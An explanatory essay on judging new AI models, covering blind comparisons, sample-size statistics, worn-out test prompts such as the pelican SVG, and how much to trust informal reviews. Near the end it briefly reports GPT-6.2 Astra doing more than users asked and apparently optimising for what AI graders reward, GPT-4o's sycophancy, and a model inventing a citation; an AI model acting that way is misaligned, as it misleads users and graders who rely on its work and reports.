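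Six graduate students also judged a small sample. With the original prompts, they agreed with one another 94% of the time and with the AI judges 89% of the time. With personalised prompts, those figures fell to 40% and 50%. This leaves the 77% without good support from human judges. It doesn't prove the AI judges wrong, though, because the sample had few personalised prompts, and the students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed them.

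The users were also simulated. A profile based on a real beginner's Reddit posts gave a similar shift, from 4% to 68%, but that test used only 25 problems and again relied on AI judges. All the tasks were short coding problems answered in a single reply, so the results may not apply to long projects or writing.

The students had to judge answers for someone whose needs they didn't share. People who test models on their own work avoid this problem, which is a good reason to do so.

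### A protocol for a small blind comparison

A person or small team can compare two models as follows.

1. Save the tasks before the new model comes out. Pick them at random from recent work, and keep the original wording and files. A set made up of the old model's failures would favour the new one, as OpenAI's test based on flagged mistakes may have done. Keep the tasks off the public internet, so that they are less likely to end up in training data.
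2. Write down what makes an answer better before reading any. A simple rule is that a correct answer beats an incorrect one, and that between two correct answers, the better one is the one that needs less editing. Also decide how many comparisons to make.
3. Run both models in the same week, with the same files and tools and at the effort settings you would pay for. Old answers may come from a version that no longer exists. If the developer is likely to withdraw the old model, though, saved answers are better than none.
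4. Hide the names. A colleague or a short script can store the answers under random codes and delete any line in which a model names itself.
5. Toss a coin for each task to decide which answer to read first. Arena found that its voters favoured the answer on the left.
6. Run each task several times if you can afford it, and keep every answer, including the bad ones.
7. Record the cost, the time and any failure to answer. Count a failure as a loss.

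Hiding the names may not be enough, because regular users can often recognise a model's style. To check, the tester can guess which model wrote each answer before looking at the codes. If most guesses are right, the comparison wasn't really blind, and the result deserves less trust. Hiding the names is also harder when comparing agents that work for hours in their own software. A colleague can run the agents and hand over only the finished work, though the tester then won't see how much help each agent needed.

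Deciding the number of comparisons in advance prevents the common mistake of stopping as soon as one model seems to be winning. Suppose a tester plans 20 comparisons of two equally good models, but checks for statistical significance after each one from the sixth onwards and stops if the result is significant. The tester has about an 11% chance of declaring a false winner, compared with 4% if they check only at the end.

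Repeated runs help measure reliability. A model that succeeds on a task 70% of the time will succeed three times in a row only 34% of the time, and someone who does that task every day will notice the failures. But ten tasks run five times each are not 50 independent comparisons, because a task that suits one model will probably suit it every time. For the calculations below, each task should count once, for example as a win for the model that wins most of its runs.

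Cost and time can matter more than a small difference in quality. Willison (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a drawing at two effort settings. At Xhigh, the drawing took 41 seconds and cost less than 6 cents. At Max, the model used 128,000 tokens on reasoning, at a cost of $1.28, and ran out before drawing anything. A tester who recorded only the finished drawings would have missed the failed run and what it cost.

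The price also has to be weighed against the cost of a bad answer. Suppose that one model costs $0.20 per task and gets 80% right, and another costs $1.00 and gets 95% right. If F is the cost of noticing and repairing a failure, the average costs per task are

$$0.20 + 0.20F \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.00 + 0.05F$$

The two models cost the same overall when F, the cost of a failure, is about $5.33. If a failure wastes ten minutes of work at $60 an hour, F is $10, and the more expensive model costs less overall ($1.50 against $2.20). If a failure takes only a second's glance and another click to fix, the cheap model is better.

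### How many comparisons it takes

If the tester has no real preference between two models, each comparison is like a coin toss. The chance that one of them wins at least 9 out of 10 is

$$2 \times \frac{10 + 1}{2^{10}} \approx 2.1\%$$

If two models are equally good and there are no ties, the chance that one of them wins at least 9 of 10 comparisons is 2.1%. Each model can win exactly nine in ten ways and all ten in one way, which makes 22 of the 1,024 possible outcomes for the two models together. The chance that one of them wins at least 8 is 10.9%, so a model needs at least 9 wins out of 10 for a result that is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Five comparisons are too few, because one model would win all five by chance 6.3% of the time.

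The table gives the number of wins needed and the chance of getting that many if the tester really prefers one model in 60%, 70% or 80% of comparisons.

| Comparisons | Wins needed | True preference 60% | True preference 70% | True preference 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| 50 | 33 | 24% | 78% | 99% |
| 100 | 61 | 46% | 98% | almost 100% |

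To plan a test, it is easier to start from the preference one wants to detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the number of comparisons is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

Here p is the true preference. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a 60% preference takes about 194 comparisons, a 70% preference about 47 and an 80% preference about 20. A 55% preference takes almost 800, which is far more than most people will do.

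These numbers count only comparisons with a winner. A tester who allows ties should drop them from the calculation and run enough extra tasks to replace them. If 30% of comparisons end in a tie, it takes about 67 tasks to get 47 with a winner. The tester should also report the number of ties, because 9 wins out of 10 means something different if the models tied on 40 other tasks.

A test of 10 tasks can reveal only a very strong preference, so a result that isn't significant doesn't mean the models are equal. If one model wins 6 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true preference runs from 26% to 88%. Even 9 wins out of 10 are compatible with a true preference as low as 56%.

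But someone who just has to pick a model doesn't need statistical significance. If the prices are the same, it makes sense to pick whichever model won more often, or toss a coin if they drew. With 10 comparisons, this finds the better model about 73% of the time if the user truly prefers it in 60% of cases, and about 90% of the time if they prefer it in 70%. Mistakes don't matter much either, because they are most common when the models are nearly equal. Statistical significance is needed for telling other people that one model is better, or for moving a whole team to a model that costs five times as much.

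### Recurring prompts and how they wear out

Many people try the same prompt on every new model instead of running a set of tasks. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 18% always used one such "golden prompt". The most famous is Willison's, which asks for a pelican riding a bicycle, drawn as an SVG, an image made up of written instructions for shapes. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he explains that pelicans and bicycles are both hard to draw, that pelicans can't ride bicycles, and that no AI company would train a model for such a ridiculous task.

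A prompt like this costs a few cents to run, and anyone can judge the result at a glance. Willison has used it since October 2024, so he can compare new drawings with old ones to see how much models have improved. He often runs it at every effort setting, and found this way that Fable 5.2 returns nothing at Max, although Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each returned a drawing.

A single prompt is a weak way to choose between two current models, because it gives only one comparison and tests only one skill. Willison asks models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. He meant the test as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models, but noticed that better pelicans mostly came from more useful models. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus*, Willison (2026) reports that this connection broke in April 2026. A 21-gigabyte model on his laptop drew a better pelican than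 Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. He very much doubted that the small model was more useful overall.

The prompt also stopped showing which good models were better. In November, Willison wrote that Google's Gemini pelicans had all been great for a while, so he also asked Gemini 4 Carbon for an animation of a giant robot stomping through New York. Meta's Muse Ember drew pelicans about as well as Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much.

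Developers may also train for a famous prompt. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that he would catch a company that did this with his prompt, because its model would draw other animals on other vehicles less well. He had kept some spare prompts secret for this purpose. When the laptop model won, he tried one of them, a flamingo on a unicycle, and again preferred that model's drawing. This made training for the pelican prompt a less likely explanation for the first win, but the flamingo prompt was no longer secret.

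Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, made the same check systematically for about $80. He combined eight animals with six vehicles and had seven models draw each of the 48 combinations three times. An AI judge rated the 1,008 images from 1 to 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd out of 48, which could mean that it is hard to draw, so Castillo also checked whether any model drew it better than its other drawings and the other models' results would predict. The largest boost was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2, and it wasn't statistically significant.

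The margins of error averaged about plus or minus 0.6 points, so a modest boost could have gone unnoticed. The method also compares each developer with the average developer, so if all seven had trained for the pelican equally, the results would suggest that the pelican was easier to draw, not that anyone had cheated. The test also can't detect whether a company has trained its models to make better SVG images in general. Google has openly worked on this, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle along with a frog on a penny-farthing. General training isn't cheating, since it helps anyone who wants an SVG image, but it makes the pelican a worse guide to a model's other abilities.

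In May 2026, Willison concluded that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark". He still uses it, and it remains good for finding faults such as the missing drawings. People with their own recurring prompts can keep them useful for longer by not publishing them and by occasionally changing details, as Castillo did with the animals and vehicles. They can also keep a few spares and replace a prompt once most new models handle it well. An old prompt that every model passes can still serve as a quick check that nothing has broken.

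## How much to believe other people's reports

Few people will run 20 blind comparisons for every new model, so most also rely on informal reports, meaning published impressions from use without a fixed protocol. A report's enthusiasm should matter less to readers than how likely its author was to write it regardless of the model's quality.

### What one report is worth

A likelihood ratio is the probability that someone would write a report if a claim is true, divided by the probability that they would write it if the claim is false. To update a belief, the reader multiplies its odds by this ratio:

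$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{false})}$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a release is a large improvement, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Suppose also that a competent user picked at random would praise a large improvement with probability 0.8 and an ordinary release with probability 0.4. Praise from this user is twice as likely if the improvement is large (a likelihood ratio of 2), so it doubles the odds to about 0.86 and raises the chance to 0.86/1.86, or about 46%.

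Because developers choose their early testers, an invited tester might praise a large improvement with probability 0.95 and an ordinary release with probability 0.8. Praise would then multiply the odds that the release is a large improvement rather than an ordinary one by only 1.19. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Who reports | Praises a large improvement | Praises an ordinary release | Chance after praise | Chance after criticism |
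| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random competent user | 80% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| Invited tester | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |

The tester's praise raises the chance by 4 points, while criticism lowers it by 20. These figures depend heavily on how often the tester praises ordinary releases. If the tester praised 60% of them instead of 80%, praise would raise the chance to 40%.

In the conclusion of *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz cites a rule called conservation of expected evidence, which follows from the same arithmetic. A reader's belief before seeing a report must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold afterward, weighted by how likely each one is. The invited tester in the example praises 84.5% of releases. Praise raises the reader's belief from 30% to 33.7%, and no praise lowers it to 9.7%, so the average is still 30% (0.845 × 33.7% + 0.155 × 9.7%). A reader who expects praise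 and gets it has therefore learned little. Someone who gets more excited with every glowing launch-day review, but never less excited when a regular reviewer stays silent, will overrate most new models.

### Why fifty reports can count for three

Likelihood ratios multiply when reports are independent. If five random users all praised the release in the example, the ratio would be 2⁵, or 32, and the chance would rise to 93%. But people who try the same model in the same week rarely give independent reports. They may have read the same launch post, follow the same people or do the same kind of work. They may also have run into the same fault, as when ChatGPT's broken router gave many of GPT-5's first users a weaker model.

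If every pair of n reports has a correlation of ρ, they are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n independent ratings each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If the ratings have correlation ρ, they share some error that averaging can't remove, and the variance of the average becomes σ²(1 + (n−1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent ratings whose average would have the same variance.

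| Reports | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 14.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 50 reports provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and even a million would provide less than 3.4 independent ones. Suppose 40 of 50 random users praise a release, exactly the share we would expect for a large improvement. If their reports were independent, the odds that the release is a large improvement would be about 8 million to one. We can roughly allow for the correlation by shrinking the evidence from 50 reports to 3.2, which lowers the probability to about 55%.

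This applies to opinions about overall quality. If 50 people post screenshots of the same bug, their reports are highly correlated, but the bug is still real.

Some reports add no evidence because they only repeat what others have written. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a well-known critic of the AI industry, called the model pretty impressive on launch day. Praise from such a critic would count for more if he had tested the model himself, but he relied on other people's reports and complained that enthusiasts had been given an early look while sceptics hadn't. Readers who have already counted those reports would be counting them twice if they also counted his. He also had a reason to welcome Astra, since he saw its use of symbolic models of the puzzle games as vindicating an argument he had made for almost a decade.

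### Signs of a useful report

*I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026) gives a good example of what to look for. Jozefiak has an AI agent that works for him overnight, and he wrote the post six days after Astra's launch.

Anyone reporting a result should name the task and the settings so readers can tell whether it applies to them. Jozefiak cites a test by Willison in which Fable 5.1 used roughly 2,000 output tokens on a prompt at medium effort and 65,927 at Max. Two people who write about "Fable 5.1" without naming the effort level may have had very different experiences. Jozefiak ran both Astra and Fable at medium and high and treats the settings as equal across the two models, but OpenAI's "medium" may not involve the same amount of thinking as Anthropic's.

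The difficulty of the task matters too. *GPT-5s Are Alive* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt tested GPT-5 on questions he had calibrated to be just out of reach of models like o3. GPT-5 Pro still failed and cited a paper that doesn't exist. Such a test is more informative than a question that both old and new models would answer correctly, for which the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

If the author publishes the model's outputs, readers can judge them by their own standards, but they can't tell how often the model does that well or that badly. Colin Fraser, another user quoted in the round-up, posts riddles that make models look foolish. Mowshowitz thinks it is good that someone checks, but objects that Fraser chooses examples to make models look bad. A set of impressive demos has the opposite bias. It is better to publish every result from a list of prompts chosen in advance.

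A comparison should name the other model. Dan Shipper, who co-wrote Every's review of Fable 5.1, said the model used about half as many tokens as Opus 5. Jozefiak reports that several people measured it using 25 to 50% more tokens than Fable 5. Both claims can be true because they compare Fable 5.1 with different models. Without the names of those models, readers would have had no way to reconcile the claims.

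It also helps to know how long the author used the model. Litt said he had spent only a couple of hours with GPT-5, and his opinion changed while he was writing. He first thought its web search was a bit better, then called it much improved after it found a reference he had been trying to find for days. Jozefiak had used Astra heavily every day, long enough to learn how quickly he reached its usage limits. A week is too short to learn whether a model still works well once a project has grown.

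Readers can better estimate how often an author would praise an ordinary release if the author discloses their interests. Jozefiak says he likes Claude and his whole agent runs on Anthropic's models, so his praise for Astra goes against his preference. If such a person would praise a large improvement by OpenAI 60% of the time and an ordinary release 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3, and praise raises the chance of a large improvement in the earlier example from 30% to 56%. The ratio may be lower for Jozefiak, because he admits he has cancelled and resubscribed to Codex before.

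Claims that go against a company's interest also deserve more trust than its usual praise. Willison (2026) noted with approval in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic announced the model as "a modest but tangible improvement" on the previous one. A company has little reason to call a great advance modest, so readers can be fairly confident that this wasn't one. The word "tangible" deserves less trust. But modesty can also benefit a company by lowering expectations and making its next announcement more believable.

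Enthusiasm from a developer might be a bad sign. *GPT-5s Are Alive* describes a pattern in which OpenAI's Sam Altman plays down impressive releases and hypes unimpressive ones. If the pattern were reliable, his praise would have a likelihood ratio below 1. But such patterns are easy to see in hindsight, and nobody seems to have counted the cases.

The author's record is the most direct guide to the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reviewer has covered ten releases and praised all three that turned out to be large improvements. If the reviewer also praised five of the other seven, the ratio is 1/(5/7), or 1.4, and new praise raises the chance that a release is a large improvement from 30% to about 38%. If the reviewer praised only one of the other seven, the ratio is 7 and the chance rises to 75%. Ten releases are too few for a precise estimate, but checking a reviewer's old posts takes only a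 few minutes.

A reviewer's good track record doesn't guarantee that their ranking of a new model is accurate. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* (2026) quotes Matt Shumer's review of GPT-5.4 in full, partly because Shumer's hype had been well calibrated in the past. Shumer called it the best model in the world by far, but the outside tests Mowshowitz collected were mixed. Artificial Analysis had it virtually tied with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Vals placed it below both Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Mercor ranked it first.

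Shumer's complaints were more useful than his ranking. GPT-5.4 planned a trip for him without considering that students on spring break would crowd the places it chose. It also stopped before finishing its tasks in OpenClaw, a program for running agents, and its website designs were far behind those of its rivals. Altman effectively admitted that all three problems were real when he replied that OpenAI would be able to fix them.

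### Compiling reactions

Mowshowitz tries to overcome the limits of single reports by collecting many. His reviews of major releases cover the developer's pitch, official scores and other people's tests, and then quote dozens of reactions. Many come from X, including replies from his own readers, and he also polls his followers. He usually sorts the reactions by subject or from positive to negative, and adds his own comments.

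One compiler had so many reactions to GPT-5 that he cut more than usual, but he tried to keep the proportions of the original sample. The proportions matter because giving praise and complaints equal space would make almost any model look controversial. Readers can't see the reactions he left out, so they still have to trust his judgement about which ones are representative. He also chooses the quotations and writes the verdict, so he could favour reactions that fit his view without noticing.

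He is open about the bias in his sample. In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, he says his followers presumably lean towards Anthropic. When Fable 5.1 came out, he added that almost nobody around him used anything except Claude or GPT. His reviews are therefore a poor way to find out whether Gemini is better than either.

He argues that comparisons within this group can still be informative. In his poll on coding, 40% of the people who chose GPT said they were switching to it because of GPT-5.4. Before Fable 5.1 and Astra launched in September 2026, his followers preferred Claude to GPT-5.6 Sol by about two to one. A day after Astra came out, they were split almost evenly between Claude and GPT.

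If his followers always lean towards Anthropic by the same amount, the lean affects the level of support but not the change from one poll to the next, which is a good reason to pay more attention to the changes. But the lean may vary, because an exciting OpenAI release could bring more OpenAI fans to the poll.

Compiling reactions also helps explain disagreements. Some users said Fable 5.1 was cheaper than Fable 5, and others said it was more expensive. Jozefiak explains that both could be right because Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75% for customers who pay by usage but hadn't raised the limits on subscriptions. A model that uses more tokens could then cost customers who pay by usage less, while subscribers reached their weekly limits sooner.

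Collecting more quotations doesn't make them independent. If they mostly come from one part of X, where people read each other's posts, 50 of them could provide about as much information as three independent ones. The outside tests in the same review may add more than another 50 reactions would.

### How his verdicts compare with outside tests

Mowshowitz judged GPT-5 to be a good but not great set of models. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, he called the Thinking version a substantial upgrade on o3, mainly because it made fewer things up, and found the fast version little better than GPT-4o. METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, found that GPT-5 was on the existing trend. That fits his verdict well, but he had seen METR's result before giving his verdict, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

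Some of his advice was about more than measured ability. He still preferred Claude Opus 4.1 for questions that needed only a little thought, although it scored 11 points lower than GPT-5 when Epoch AI tested both on GPQA Diamond. That benchmark consists of hard science questions, so it doesn't measure which model is nicer to use for quick questions.

The comparison is harder for Fable 5.1. Mowshowitz thought it was excellent but saw mostly modest gains in Anthropic's benchmarks. He also thought, with large error bars, that OpenAI had improved more from Sol to Astra than Anthropic had from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Epoch's index was consistent with that, but on Astra's launch day Artificial Analysis's index showed the opposite, with Fable 5.1 about 4 points above Fable 5 and Astra level with Sol.

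The newsletter Latent Space lists further disappointing results for Astra from Artificial Analysis. Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol at Max effort and lost 2 to 3 points on each of three tests. These results contradicted the story that Astra dominated totally, and some users questioned the index in response. Mowshowitz also concluded that the index underrated Astra.

The next day's revision of the index put Astra ahead of Sol, which makes Mowshowitz's verdict look better. But only the choice of tests had changed, so the revision is weak evidence that users' impressions were right and the original index was wrong. People who reject every test that disagrees with their impressions can never discover that those impressions are mistaken. The objection would be more convincing if the critics had named the tests they distrusted before seeing the scores. Mowshowitz called such retroactive changes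 more than a little suspicious, although this one supported his verdict.

Outside tests support the first half of his verdict on Fable 5.2, that it is worth using for hard or long tasks. It scored well above Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index and also beat it on GDPx, though the GDPx gap is small enough to be luck.

These tests can't confirm the second half, that Fable is little better than Opus 5.5 for most other purposes, because they contain few of the easy tasks that make up most people's use. For those tasks, Mowshowitz relies more on his own experience, such as finding Opus 5.5 better at editing. Anthropic's advice to use Opus 5.5 for most tasks supports him, and it is fairly credible because Anthropic charges more for Fable.

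Outside tests also qualify some of Anthropic's claims that Mowshowitz repeats in his review. Anthropic announced that Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, and Mowshowitz called it substantially faster. According to O'Shei, Artificial Analysis measured a wait of more than four minutes before the model's first output. The model also produced 275 million tokens over the nine tests, almost four times the median for competing models. Even if a model generates text faster, users can still face a long wait if it thinks for longer first.

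### When to rely on informal reports

Informal reports are a bad way to measure anything a test can count. People who post them rarely record failures and successes consistently, and readers don't know how many others had a different experience and didn't post. Detecting a small difference between two models would also take hundreds of blind comparisons, which casual use doesn't provide. A benchmark with enough tasks can detect that one model solves 2% more programming problems than another, but a hundred posts on X probably can't.

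Mowshowitz argues the opposite in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*. He says benchmarks give a general sense of the field but have never been less useful for ranking the best models. In his view, people have to use the models, read reports from others who have, and work through the contradictions.

The top models' benchmark scores are often too close to tell the models apart. But informal impressions are even noisier, so close scores alone aren't a reason to trust impressions. The argument for trusting impressions works only if the models differ more in ways that benchmarks don't measure, such as tone or whether they understand what a user wants.

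GPT-6.2 Astra seems to be such a case. In November 2026 it came second on Artificial Analysis's index and first on GDPx. But Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most of the feedback he saw was negative. The model could solve extremely hard problems, but it had trouble working out what users were asking for and often did more than they asked. He also thought it was good at producing what an AI grader would reward. If so, tests that use AI graders may overrate it.

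Mowshowitz's sample leans towards Anthropic, which could explain some of the hostility. But Every's team, which has praised models from both companies, also thought that GPT-6.2 Astra lacked judgement. Altman, who had a strong incentive to defend the model, wrote that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". These sources have different biases, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the same complaint from 50 of Mowshowitz's followers. They aren't fully independent, since Mowshowitz reads Every's reviews.

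Informal reports were also right about GPT-4o's sycophancy and the faults that Anthropic later confirmed in Claude, when the companies' own tests had found nothing wrong. Reports help in such cases because nobody has designed a test for the problem yet. The table shows which kind of evidence is better for some common questions.

| Question | Better evidence | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model solve more problems that have a checkable answer? | Tests with the same setup for every model | They count failures as well as successes |
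| Does a particular fault exist? | A report that includes the prompt, settings and output | One clear example is enough |
| How common is the fault? | Logs or repeated tests | Posts don't reveal how many people were unaffected |
| Is the model pleasant to work with, and does it understand requests? | Reports from people who do similar work | Few benchmarks measure this |
| Has the model become slightly worse? | The same large test, repeated over time | Small changes are hard to notice in ordinary use |

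Reports and tests work best together when the reports suggest what to test. Jozefiak had read that many developers were going back from Claude Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, because the new model treated small issues as crises and wrote a thousand lines of code to fix them. He didn't believe it, so he tried both and found that Opus 4.8 was better for some of his work.
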